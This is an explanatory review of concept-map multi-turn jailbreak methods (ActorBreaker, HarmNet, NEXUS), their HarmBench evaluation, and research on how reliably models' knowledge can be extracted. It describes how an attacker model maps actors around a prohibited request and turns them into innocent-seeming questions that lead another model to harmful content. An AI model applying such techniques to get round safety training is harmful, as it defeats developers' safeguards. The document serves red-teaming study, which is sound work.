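# Mapping harmful topics from a language model's own knowledge: use in red-teaming and risk of misuse

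## What does it mean to map a harmful topic from a model's own knowledge?

Mapping a harmful topic means asking a language model which people, books, organisations and events are connected to a subject it should not help with, and how. The answers form a concept map, a network of entities and relationships around one prohibited request. Red teams, who try to make a system fail so that its developers can fix the failures, use these maps to find questions that look innocent but lead towards content the model should withhold. Malicious users can do the same. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach with a method called ActorBreaker.

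### Two kinds of training

A chatbot's training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web. In the process it learns associations, such as between a composer and an opera, or a mining company and the river it polluted. These associations include harmful subjects, because newspapers, histories and court reports discuss them, usually alongside many ordinary people and things. Later, in safety training, developers show the model requests it should turn down and adjust it until it refuses them.

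Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, observed that pre-training uses a larger and more varied dataset than safety training, so the model has many abilities that safety training doesn't address. They called this problem "mismatched generalization" and illustrated it mostly with requests in unusual formats. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to subject matter, noting that the pre-training data include some specific unsafe content that the safety-training data leave out, so the model may answer questions about it. Subject matter is more relevant than format to concept maps. A question about the forger's favourite gallery is in plain English and an ordinary format, but nobody would think to include it in a set of requests to refuse.

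### The parts of a test

The term "red team" comes from military war games, in which the red team plays the opponent and the blue team defends. Computer security borrowed the term, and AI developers took it from there. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, when formal red teams for these models barely existed. It uses the interviews to define the activity as limit-seeking, non-malicious and manual.

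The "manual" part is out of date because software now does much of the work, partly because people testing by hand cannot explore the full range of situations a model might meet, as Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *HarmBench*. The "non-malicious" part still matters because red teamers and attackers both look for jailbreaks, which are inputs or conversations that get a model to produce content its safety training should make it withhold. They differ in their intent and in what they do with the results. For red teamers, the working definition that Inie and colleagues use includes sharing the outputs with peers to benefit model development and public knowledge.

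A test starts from a harmful target, the prohibited request around which the tester draws the map. Some jailbreaks fit in one message. ActorBreaker's are multi-turn, that is, spread over several messages in one conversation. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a comparison of five multi-turn methods, set out the arrangement formally. At turn *t* the attacker sends a message *q*ₜ, and the tested model *M* returns

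*r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁),

where *H*ₜ₋₁ is everything that both sides have written up to that point. The attacker sees the text of the answers and nothing else: no model parameters, no hidden instructions from the developer, no output from safety filters. Because each answer depends on the whole history, no single message has to contain the harmful request, and the early answers may be harmless as well. This is awkward for safety measures that work best when one message states the harmful intent openly.

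In these experiments, the attacker model plans and writes the questions, the tested model answers them, and the judge (a model or a person) scores the answers. Many papers call the tested model the "victim model" or "target model", and "target model" is easy to confuse with the harmful target.

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful targets for which the judge finds that the tested model gave harmful content. If a red team tries 200 targets and the judge finds harmful answers for 50, the rate is 25%.

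The success rate is less simple than it looks, partly because papers differ in how many attempts a target gets. By default, Ren and colleagues pick three actors (people or things in the map) for each target and build a conversation of up to five questions from each actor, so a target has three chances to count as a success. Mazeika and colleagues define the rate over individual test cases, so a target doesn't count as a success just because the third try worked.

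The choice of judge matters at least as much. ActorBreaker uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to grade answers from 1 to 5 for how harmful and detailed they are, and counts only a 5 as a success. Ren and colleagues checked this choice against the majority view of ten human annotators per query. For conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 70% when judged by the annotators and 74% when judged by GPT-4o. It was 56% with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, and 96% with OpenAI's moderation tool. GPT-4o therefore looks like a reasonable stand-in for human judgement here, but a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

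### HarmBench, the common set of targets

ActorBreaker's main results, and the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, use harmful targets from HarmBench. Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in February 2024 because papers on automated red-teaming had no common standard for evaluation. They counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. They also showed that changing the maximum length of the tested model's answer, which nobody had standardised, could change the measured success rate by up to 30%.

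HarmBench contains 510 harmful targets, which its creators call "behaviours", of four kinds:

- 200 standard behaviours, which are short requests that make sense by themselves;
- 100 copyright behaviours, which ask for protected text;
- 100 contextual behaviours, which come with a background passage that the request refers to;
- 110 multimodal behaviours, which come with an image.

The behaviours fall into seven categories by subject: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm. Some studies use only part of the set. Zhang and colleagues, for example, run their comparison on 159 behaviours that earlier multi-turn work had used.

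To choose the behaviours, the researchers had GPT-4 condense the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. They used it as a guide to write, by hand, requests for behaviours that would break laws or widely held norms. They then made several passes to remove or alter "dual-intent" requests, which many people would make for good reasons. Their example is writing encryption functions, which are used in both security software and ransomware.

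This filtering makes the targets fairly clear-cut, so nobody needs to argue over whether the model should have refused. But the questions a tester draws from a concept map are dual-intent almost by design, since a history student could ask most of them. A HarmBench score therefore measures whether a conversation produced clearly prohibited content, but not which of the earlier questions the model should have declined.

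A high score is also limited evidence of real-world danger. Mazeika and colleagues count a test case as successful if the model produced the prohibited content or clearly tried to, so even a buggy program counts. They chose this rule to separate failures of a model's safety training from its competence. Copyright behaviours are the exception, since the model has to reproduce the actual text. The researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 to apply the rule, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that it agrees with human judgements about as well as GPT-4 does.

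A determined person could also look up some harmful information online. One of the HarmBench researchers sampled 20 requests from each of three sets and spent ten minutes searching with Google. The search turned up answers for 50% and 55% of the requests in two older datasets, and for none of HarmBench's contextual behaviours. With one searcher and such small samples, these figures are a rough indication at best. Still, HarmBench's standard behaviours follow the pattern of the older datasets, so they are probably not all much harder to look up.

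Any such collection also reflects its makers' view of what counts as harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of prompts, categories and metrics defines harmfulness as much as it measures it. The paper draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. HarmBench, for example, started from the policies of four American companies. A concept map reflects the same choices, because the tester builds it around a target from the dataset.

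### Asking around the subject

To map a harmful topic, a tester asks a model what is connected with the topic instead of asking for the harmful information itself. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to explain how stage magicians saw a person in half. The model refuses a direct request. The tester then asks what is connected with the trick, and the model lists the conjuror who made it famous, the workshop that builds the cabinets, a magicians' society whose rules forbid members to explain it, and a television series that exposed it. Each of these is an actor. An actor together with its relationship to the trick is a clue, and each clue can start a test conversation. The relationship is useful because it suggests what to ask. For example, a tester who knows that the workshop builds the cabinets, and not just its name, can ask natural questions about carpentry.

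The tester makes the map in a pre-attack stage, before asking the tested model any questions. In ActorBreaker, the map has a fixed set of categories, which Ren and colleagues adapted from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Latour's theory treats human and non-human participants in a network as equals, so an "actor" can be a book or a social movement as well as a person.

### One method, two names

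Ren and colleagues posted the first version of their paper as a preprint in October 2024, under the title *Derail Yourself*. That version called the method ActorAttack and presented the finding mainly as a weakness of language models in long conversations. The paper appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), with the title changed to *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* and the method renamed ActorBreaker.

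The explanation changed more than the procedure between the two versions. The ACL version emphasizes "natural distribution shift", its term for the gap between ordinary questions related to a harmful subject and the explicit requests used in safety training. In this explanation, the main problem is that safety training covers too narrow a range of subjects, and the length of the conversation is secondary. Both versions report success rates of 84.5% against GPT-4o and 60% against o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Readers can safely treat ActorAttack and ActorBreaker as the same method. The older name, ActorAttack, still appears because the public code uses it, while Zhang and colleagues use ActorBreaker.

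### What "self-generated" means

The clues are self-generated, meaning that they come from a model's memory and not from a person or a search engine. Ren and colleagues contrast this with Crescendo, an earlier multi-turn method that relies on example conversations written by people. They argue that a fixed set of examples steers every new conversation towards the same few patterns.

Despite the word "self", the attacking model is usually different from the model being tested. In the main experiments, GPT-4o draws all the maps and writes all the questions, and it is also one of the six tested models. The other five are GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3. None of the six is a current model. When Ren and colleagues later needed conversations for safety training, they used two models from different developers, WizardLM-2 to ask the questions and a DeepSeek model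 to answer them.

Ren and colleagues suggest that a map drawn from one model's knowledge can be used against another because developers train on similar data. ActorBreaker relies heavily on this overlap. Its attacker model first drafts the whole conversation alone, writing the questions and guessing the answers, before the tested model sees any of it. Sometimes the tested model has no knowledge of the actor, which shows that the two models' knowledge overlaps only in part. The method then drops that conversation and moves to another clue. Ren and colleagues report that this typically happens at the first question, so little effort is wasted.

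The paper's final title implies more than the procedure requires. A concept map holds facts about a subject, such as who did what, which book describes it, and which body regulates it. It does not record where a model's refusals are weak, and the attacker model does not need that information. Testers find those weaknesses by holding the conversations and scoring the answers.

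## How does a model build the map?

ActorBreaker builds a concept map for every harmful target using the same six kinds of connection, which Ren and colleagues chose in advance. The attacker model supplies the names under each one from its own knowledge.

### The two-layer tree

The map is a tree, which is a set of points, called nodes, connected by lines that branch out from a single root and never form a loop. The root is the harmful target. Below it are six nodes, one for each type of actor: creation, execution, distribution, reception, facilitation and regulation. Each type branches into leaves, which are the names of particular actors. The tree has two layers, not counting the root.

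The types sort actors by how they influence the target. Distribution, for example, covers actors who spread the harmful behaviour or information. Most of the other types have little explanation beyond their names. Creation probably covers whoever or whatever created the target, execution those who carry it out, reception those who receive it or react to it, facilitation those who help it along, and regulation those who restrict it. The model looks for both people and things under each type.

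Ren and colleagues write the pre-attack stage as two lines:

G_inst ~ p(x, G_concept; θ)

C ~ G_inst

Here x is the harmful target, written out as text, and G_concept is the blank form with its six types. The symbol θ stands for the attacker model's parameters, the numbers that training has set and that hold whatever the model knows. The letter p stands for a probability distribution over all the ways the model might fill in the form, and "~" means "is drawn from". (A statistician would probably write p(G_inst | x, G_concept; θ) for the probability of one particular tree, given the target and the form. The meaning is the same.)

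The first line means that the attacker model takes the target and the blank form and produces one completed tree, G_inst, out of many possible ones. "Inst" is short for "instantiated", which means filled in with actual cases. The second line means that the clues, C = [c₁, …, cₙ], are taken from that tree. Each clue consists of a leaf and the edge above it. The edge only connects the leaf to its type, but the model also writes a sentence, the useful part, explaining how the actor is connected with the target.

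In the first line, Ren and colleagues set the attacker model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to 1, so a second run on the same target can produce different names. They set the tested model's temperature to 0, which makes its answers nearly repeatable. In the second line, chance affects which clues the method picks. With the usual three clues per target, each test leaves out at least three of the six clue types.

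The design is meant to produce different trees for different targets, and different conversations for different types within a tree. The types are there to vary the conversations. If a tester simply asked a model for a dozen names connected with a crime, it might well list a dozen criminals, whereas the form makes it name a regulator and a publisher too.

### A worked example: the ending of a novel

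Suppose a publisher trains a model on its office files, and then trains it never to reveal how an unpublished novel ends. The novel, *Nine Winters at Harrow Lock*, is invented for this example and is about a lock-keeper whose neighbours accuse her of flooding their village. The publisher asks a tester to find out whether the model will reveal the ending. Outside models have no information about the book, so the tester uses a second copy of the publisher's model as the attacker model.

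The target x is "Reveal how *Nine Winters at Harrow Lock* ends." The attacker model would refuse that request, but it has no reason to refuse when the tester asks who has had a hand in the book. It fills in the form like this:

| Type | Actor | Relationship to the ending | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | The author | Wrote the ending after discarding two others | Early drafts and interviews may bear on the ending |
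| Execution | The typesetter | Laid out the last chapter as a court transcript | The story ends with a trial |
| Distribution | The bookseller | Takes advance orders, using the publisher's information sheet | Shops know the genre and the premise, and probably little else |
| Reception | The reviewer | Read an early copy and promised to keep the ending quiet | Somebody outside the firm has an opinion of the ending |
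| Facilitation | The agent | Is selling a sequel about the same lock-keeper | The lock-keeper survives |
| Regulation | The lawyer | Checked the last chapter for libel, because the judge in it resembles a real one | The judge probably behaves badly |

These six actors are all people, but the model also looks for things, and might add the author's notebook, the page proofs, the shop catalogue, a reading-group guide, the publishing contract and the lawyer's confidentiality agreement. The tree would then have 12 leaves and 18 edges. The top six edges join the root to the six types and are the same for every target, so only the 12 edges below them are specific to this novel.

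Suppose the method draws the typesetter, the agent and the lawyer. The agent's clue would be "Facilitation: the agent, who is selling a sequel about the same lock-keeper." Like the published examples, it gives a type, a name and a short statement of the connection. The sequel's existence reveals that the heroine lives, though nobody would think of a sequel as a secret. With the typesetter's transcript and the lawyer's worries about the judge, a tester could make a fair guess at the last chapter before asking the tested model anything.

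ActorBreaker starts a new conversation for each clue, so it doesn't combine them. The agent's conversation has to reach the ending without any information from the typesetter's. But a person reading the map can combine the clues, which is a reason to look at the whole map as well as the final score.

The example also shows that some clues can be much more useful than others. The bookseller hasn't read the book and can't provide many further leads, but the tree has no weights or scores, so the bookseller and the agent count equally. This method can identify a poor clue only by trying it.

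The types also overlap. The agent sells rights, which is arguably distribution, and a reviewer who describes the plot is spreading it. Two of the published examples, which start from historical laws, have the same problem. The attacker model filed one under execution and the other under facilitation, although the form has a heading for regulation. This probably makes little difference to a conversation, because the sentence about the connection matters more than the label. But it makes success rates harder to compare by actor type, since the type partly depends on which heading the model happened to choose.

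### From clues to questions

The attacker model plans a series of questions that lead from the actor to the target. In an optional step, a model reads each reply and adjusts the plan. Without this step, the questions are sent as planned.

The map stays fixed during this process. When the method drops a clue, it takes the replacement from the same set, and the attacker model adds no new names. The test therefore never covers an actor that the model left out of the tree. For example, if the publisher's model left out the translator, who has also read the last chapter, the tester will never ask about translation.

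### The debt to actor-network theory

Ren and colleagues cite Latour's 1987 book *Science in Action* for the theory behind the tree, actor-network theory. Sociologists in Paris, including Latour and Michel Callon, developed it from the early 1980s to study how scientific facts and technologies come about. Latour (1997) writes in *On actor-network theory* that an actor can be anything, "provided it is granted to be the source of an action".

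The classic case study, *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986), follows three researchers who wanted to restock scallops in St Brieuc Bay, on the north coast of Brittany, in the 1970s. They had seen Japanese farmers raise scallop larvae on underwater collectors, and hoped that the local species would anchor itself in the same way. They argued that everybody's interests depended on whether it would. The fishermen needed scallops to catch in future years, other scientists lacked knowledge of the species, and the scallops needed protection from starfish and dredging.

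The plan seemed to work at first. About a hundred larvae anchored, enough to convince the researchers' colleagues, but in later years the collectors stayed empty. Then, one Christmas Eve, the fishermen went into the protected area and took the scallops that had grown from the first larvae. Callon describes both events as actors dropping out of an alliance, and does not treat the fishermen's behaviour as social and the scallops' as merely natural.

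ActorBreaker takes two useful ideas from this tradition. The first is to list people and objects together. Otherwise, a tester might think of the typesetter and forget the page proofs. The second is that an actor matters because of its connections. The bookseller is on the map of the novel only because of the advance orders.

In most other respects the tree is unlike an actor-network. The biggest difference is that its six types are set in advance. Callon tells the observer to follow the actors and see how they define one another, "instead of imposing a pre-established grid of analysis", and the blank form is such a grid. In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour similarly complains that conventional sociologists start from social groups when they should end with them. He wants sociology to be "the tracing of associations", which means going out and finding what is connected with what. The attacker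 model fills in the form from memory instead.

The tree also has a fixed centre, the target. Every actor connects to it through a type, and no edge joins two actors. By contrast, Latour says an actor-network may have "no strategically positioned nodes".

The missing edges can matter. Suppose the lawyer made the author rewrite the last chapter after the reviewer's copy had gone out. The reviewer then knows an outdated ending. A tester would want to know this, because a model that reveals the old ending hasn't leaked the secret. But the form has no place to record this link between the lawyer and the reviewer. A sociologist tracing the network would have a good chance of finding it by asking the reviewer where the copy came from and what happened next.

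By 1997, Latour was unhappy with the word "network", as he explained in *On Recalling ANT*. He had used it to mean a series of transformations, in which whatever passes along a connection changes on the way. He complained that, since the web arrived, people had taken it to mean instant access to unaltered information. ActorBreaker's map is closer to the web sense, because each edge in its tree is a fixed statement about two things and nothing passes along it.

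This comparison could be too hard on ActorBreaker, because actor-network theorists also use grids and centres to some extent. Callon organises the scallop story into four stages that he named himself, and admits that it is "centered around the three researchers". He argues that observers may choose any vocabulary, as long as they use the same one for people and for nature. ActorBreaker meets that condition, since it applies the same six types to people and things. The difference between the centres is harder to dismiss. The researchers at St Brieuc tried to make themselves indispensable, succeeded for a while and then failed. A harmful target can't lose its place in the tree, because the tester put it there before looking for any actors.

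The fixed form is a sensible choice for a red team because it gives the model a stopping point, whereas tracing from one actor to the next could go on forever. It also means that every target gets the same treatment. But the theory is no evidence that these six types are the right ones. Neither Latour nor Callon proposed them, and a list of five or nine would be no more or less consistent with the theory. Experiments are needed to show whether the six types cover everything that matters about a target.

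### HarmNet's layers

A more elaborate design lets the model choose the headings. *A Framework for Adaptive Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Narula, Rafiei Asl and colleagues, 2025) introduced HarmNet, whose map has three layers of topics, sentences and entities below the target. A companion paper by the same team, *NEXUS* (Rafiei Asl, Narula and colleagues, 2025), describes the map more fully. Like ActorBreaker, both methods get the map's contents from a language model. Some other teams start from an outside database.

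A model first reduces the harmful request to a core goal, g. It then proposes related topics and, for each one, writes several sentences that put it in a realistic setting. Finally, it links each sentence to a few entities from fixed classes. HarmNet gives tools, techniques and regulations as examples of these classes, and NEXUS gives humans, strategies, equipment and regulations. For the novel, one topic might be "sequels", with the sentence "The agent is offering publishers a second book about the same lock-keeper" and the agent as the entity. Each combination of topic, sentence and entity then leads to a series of questions.

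HarmNet also filters what the model proposes, which ActorBreaker does not. The filters use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists *u* and *v*, treated as arrows in space:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and the bars stand for the length of an arrow. The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Narula and colleagues keep a topic only if its cosine with the goal reaches a set threshold. A sentence has to pass two tests:

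- relevance: its cosine with the goal is at least τₛ;
- redundancy: its cosine with every other sentence kept for that topic is below a second threshold, τ_d.

A toy case with two numbers per text shows what the tests do. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.) Let the goal be (1, 0), and let the model propose three sentences about the sequel:

- A, "The agent is selling a second book about the lock-keeper", at (0.8, 0.6);
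- B, "A publisher has offered to buy the lock-keeper's next story", at (0.6, 0.8);
- C, "The second book opens with the lock in ruins", at (0.6, −0.8).

All these arrows have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products. The cosines with the goal are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for both B and C. If τₛ is 0.5, all three are relevant enough. But the cosine of A and B is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so if τ_d is 0.9, the program can keep only one of them. If it keeps A, it drops B. The cosine of A and C is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so it also keeps C, which is no closer to the goal than B but is much less similar to A.

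Raising the relevance threshold τₛ can narrow the map, however many sentences the model writes, because sentences that are all close to the goal are also close to each other and more likely to fail the redundancy test. If two arrows both lie within some angle of the goal, they are at most twice that angle apart, so two sentences that pass the relevance test have a cosine of at least 2τₛ² − 1. At τₛ = 0.5 this minimum is −0.5, which hardly restricts anything. At τₛ = 0.95 it is about 0.8, and a redundancy threshold of 0.8 would then leave at most one sentence per topic.

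In NEXUS, the model itself scores each topic from 0 to 1 for how closely it relates to the goal, and a program then discards any topic whose cosine similarity with an accepted one is above 0.8. The search begins with the highest-scoring topics and sentences. If no sentence is good enough, NEXUS goes back and generates new topics, so its map can grow during the search, unlike ActorBreaker's.

Scores would help keep a clue like the bookseller, which a relevance test might well discard. But they measure similarity of meaning, which is different from connection. "The typesetter prefers narrow margins in the last chapter" has little in common with "Reveal how the novel ends", yet the typesetter has read the whole ending. A filter based on similarity may drop such a clue and keep sentences that sound more like the forbidden request. ActorBreaker would keep the typesetter because its edges record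 how an actor is connected to the target, so it doesn't need to measure similarity.

HarmNet is no closer than ActorBreaker to actor-network theory. Its topics are open, but its classes of entity are fixed, so the fixed categories are now at the bottom of the map instead of the top. Everything on the map also still relates to one goal.

Unlike ActorBreaker, HarmNet then tries out its questions on the tested model before the real test, has a judge score the replies, and removes the branches that score badly. Its finished map therefore reflects one particular model's weaknesses, unlike ActorBreaker's. Narula and colleagues report higher success rates than ActorBreaker's, but this trial run may account for some of the difference, so the rates don't show how much the layered map itself contributes.

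## How complete and reliable is a map drawn from a model's memory?

ActorBreaker uses whatever names the attacker model supplies, so a concept map can leave out important actors or include false ones. Researchers have measured both problems on harmless subjects in work on knowledge materialisation, which means questioning a model repeatedly to extract its knowledge as a structured set of facts. Most of this work comes from Simon Razniewski and his co-authors in Dresden, who call their method GPTKB ("KB" stands for knowledge base).

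### The GPTKB procedure

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the procedure in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024). It begins with a seed entity, the first thing to ask the model about. They chose Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined something like hyperlinks in 1945.

1. The program asks the model for every fact it knows about the seed, written as triples. A triple has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Vannevar Bush, birth place, Everett). The prompt suggests giving many more facts for famous subjects than for obscure ones.
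2. The same model sorts the objects. Some are entities, such as Everett or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Others are literals, which are plain values such as dates and numbers.
3. Each new entity joins a queue and becomes the subject of its own question.
4. The program repeats these steps layer by layer. MIT is one step from Bush, Alan Turing is two and Kyoto is three.

Afterwards, a clean-up stage merges relations that mean the same thing, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", and removes some duplicate people.

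With GPTKB, unlike an ordinary quiz, nobody has to decide the questions in advance, so it can reveal knowledge that a quiz's author might not think to test. ActorBreaker's tree is also somewhat open-ended, but it stops at the first set of names. For the novel in the earlier example, GPTKB would continue with questions about the typesetter, then the typesetter's firm, and so on.

### Three large runs

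Hu and various colleagues have carried out three large runs. They describe the second in *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) and the third in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026).

| Version | Model | Triples | Entities | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4o mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 27 hours |
| 1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,136 | 18 days |
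| 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 70 days |

The totals are a poor measure of how much each model knows. The researchers stopped the first two runs at the tenth layer. Those runs also identified entities mainly by name, so "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region" count as two places, while Munich the city and *Munich* the film count as one thing.

Version 2.0 fixes much of this by giving each entity an identifier and a short description. Whenever a name comes up, a model compares it with similar entries and decides whether it refers to a new entity. Hu and colleagues report that this reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. The knowledge base would have listed 365 members of the eurozone without this step, and it still lists 30 when there are only 21.

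### How many of the facts are true?

Hu and colleagues checked 1,000 triples from the first run by searching the web for each and having another model, Llama 3.1 70B, judge whether the results supported it. The model judged only 31% of the triples to be supported, another 61% to be plausible and 7% to be false.

A smaller comparison in the same paper is more relevant to ActorBreaker because it includes GPT-4o, which ActorBreaker uses to draw its maps. On sets of about 20,000 entities, the web supported 38% of triples from GPT-4o mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. Even with GPT-4o, a quick search failed to confirm roughly one statement in five.

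Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined version 1.5 in more depth in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*. They drew 100 triples and 100 entities from each layer and used the same kind of web check, with five search results per item. About 75% of the triples were true, or 80.5% including plausible ones. The automated judge seems reasonably good. When Hu and colleagues checked 100 triples by hand, they also found 75% correct, though they counted 14% as wrong, compared with 19.5% in the automated check.

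Accuracy was highest for locations (75.7%) and people (74.2%) and lowest for business (68.9%) and sports (67.5%), where facts are often numerical and go out of date. Politics had the highest share of false statements, at 27.3%.

Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples that they couldn't verify. In 32, the subject was fine but the object was wrong, though usually related to the right answer. One triple listed William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. McKinley did represent Ohio in Congress, but for a different district and in the nineteenth century. Only 9 of the 50 had a subject that was non-existent, ambiguous or very obscure. In a concept map, a model is therefore more likely to give a real actor a false connection than to make up the actor.

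Human checkers judged 94.5% of 200 triples from version 2.0 true, and an automated check of 1,000 gave 92.8%. Part of the improvement over version 1.5 comes from the descriptions that version 2.0 supplies, which make triples easier to judge. Without one, for example, a judge may not know whether a triple about "Munich" means the city or the film. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) repeated the automated check without the descriptions, and the figure fell to 80%, which is probably the fairer number to compare with version 1.5's 75%.

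The evidence is mixed on whether models make more errors about obscure things. With GPT-4o mini, quality fell as the program moved away from the seed. With GPT-4.1, it stayed about the same, even though fewer and fewer of the entities appeared in Wikidata, a large public database that volunteers maintain.

### Biases and inconsistencies

The audit also found that version 1.5 covers different fields very unevenly. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 60% belonged to the humanities and 23.8% to the arts, compared with 4% for technology and 0.2% for science. Yet when the researchers had the model list top-level categories, it included science, technology, engineering and mathematics as separate categories alongside the humanities and the arts. The contents can therefore be unbalanced even when the headings are balanced, and this may well be true of ActorBreaker's six types too.

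Among people in the knowledge base with a stated nationality, 31.5% were American and 12.4% British. Only 3.6% were Indian and about 1% Chinese, although each country has nearly a fifth of the world's population. This comparison is rough because the knowledge base includes dead people. As expected with English prompts, 91.5% of the content was in English. The rest formed separate clusters, and only 22.6% of the paths from an English entity to a non-English one returned to English. A tester who asks in English about an event in Japan could therefore miss much of what the model knows about it.

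Some of the inconsistencies are basic. Marriage goes both ways, but only 16% of the marriages in version 1.5 are recorded in both directions, and only 23% of the sibling relationships are. To test whether the missing half was absent only because the crawl hadn't requested it, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 one-way marriages and asked GPT-4.1 for the other direction. It gave the right spouse 9% of the time, no answer 13% of the time, and a made-up answer the other 78%.

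Any map that starts from a central point can miss links that the model recalls only from the other end. ActorBreaker has this problem because it queries the model only about the target, not about the actors. For example, the publisher's model might mention *Nine Winters at Harrow Lock* when asked about a translator who worked on it, but leave her out when asked who worked on the novel.

### How much does the model leave out?

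Accuracy is easier to measure than completeness, which requires a list of what the model could have said. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) built such lists from Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages per entity. Each entity's list had about 110 reference facts. In September and October 2026, they gave 20 models the GPTKB prompt for 500 entities. They measured precision, the share of a model's statements that the sources support, and recall, the share of the reference facts that the model's answer covers.

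No model recalled more than 35% of the facts, and models that state more tend to be wrong more often. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, at 34.9%, but its precision was only 64%. GPT-5.4 had 26.4% recall and 84.4% precision. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but its recall was just 8.9%.

These recall figures of about a third may understate what a model knows, because some of the reference facts are trivial or off-topic and the judge sometimes required nearly the same wording. But 20 web pages contain only about 41% of the information in 200, so a fuller reference list would probably lower recall. The comparisons between settings are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers, and three of them are relevant to concept maps.

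- **Popularity.** GPT-5.4's recall was 24.2% for the least popular entities and 38.7% for the most popular. Its precision barely changed. With this model, then, obscurity leads mainly to omissions.
- **Fixed forms.** When the prompt limited GPT-5.4 to a set list of relations from Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for web pages, precision was 83.9% and recall 11.7%. With the same vocabulary but no set list, precision was 70.9% and recall 22.2%. ActorBreaker's form restricts the types of actor and not the relations, so the effect may not carry over, but a fixed form could well have a similar cost.
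- **Effort.** Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities at its lowest reasoning setting and for 15 at its highest. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed very little.

Giordano and Razniewski also asked three models about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait". The right answer was an empty list. GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

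### Asking the same thing ten times

If a model's map were a faithful copy of its knowledge, drawing it twice would give the same result. Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested this in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* with small maps, each restricted to one subject: ancient Babylon, the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, or the DAX 40, an index of large German companies. For each subject, they ran GPTKB ten times on GPT-4.1 mini with identical settings, including a temperature of 0.

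They measured exact overlap with the Jaccard index. For two sets of names, A and B, it is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of names in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Their example has a first run that finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and a second that finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. The runs share one name exactly, out of four different names, so the index is 1/4 = 0.25.

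That seems too strict, since both names refer to the same temple. A second measure therefore uses embeddings and counts two names as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.95. By this measure, two of the three names in the first run have a match (66.7%), as do both names in the second (100%), for an average of 83.3%.

| Subject | Average entities per run | Exact overlap (Jaccard) | Close matches in meaning |
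|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 1,670 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 0.41 | 61.3% |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 0.51 | 69.0% |

The two measures are on different scales. When two lists are equally long, a Jaccard index of 0.33 means that about half of each list appears in the other, and 0.51 means about two-thirds. So for Babylon, allowing for different wording raises the agreement only from roughly 50% to 58%.

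Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the extracted knowledge is "consistent but variably expressed", which seems too generous. They report that 1,060 entities in one Babylon run had no exact match in the next, and only 152 of these had a close match in meaning. They traced 20 of the missing entities by hand. Five appeared in the second run under another name, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk", so the automatic measure misses some matches. Two had become literals. The other 13 were absent, ten of them because the second run never reached the entity that had led to them.

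Well-known entities were more stable across runs. For Babylon, 72.3% of the most popular quarter of entities had close matches, compared with 48.7% of entities missing from Wikidata. The number of triples about an entity also varied. One run produced 14 triples about Hammurabi and another produced 40. Two runs each produced seven triples about the Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth, and the other eight produced none.

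Changing the seed or raising the temperature to 1, ActorBreaker's setting for its attacker model, made almost no difference, and the Jaccard index for Babylon stayed at 0.32 or 0.33. Changing the language mattered far more. Across ten languages, only 28.1% of entities had a close match, even after translation into English.

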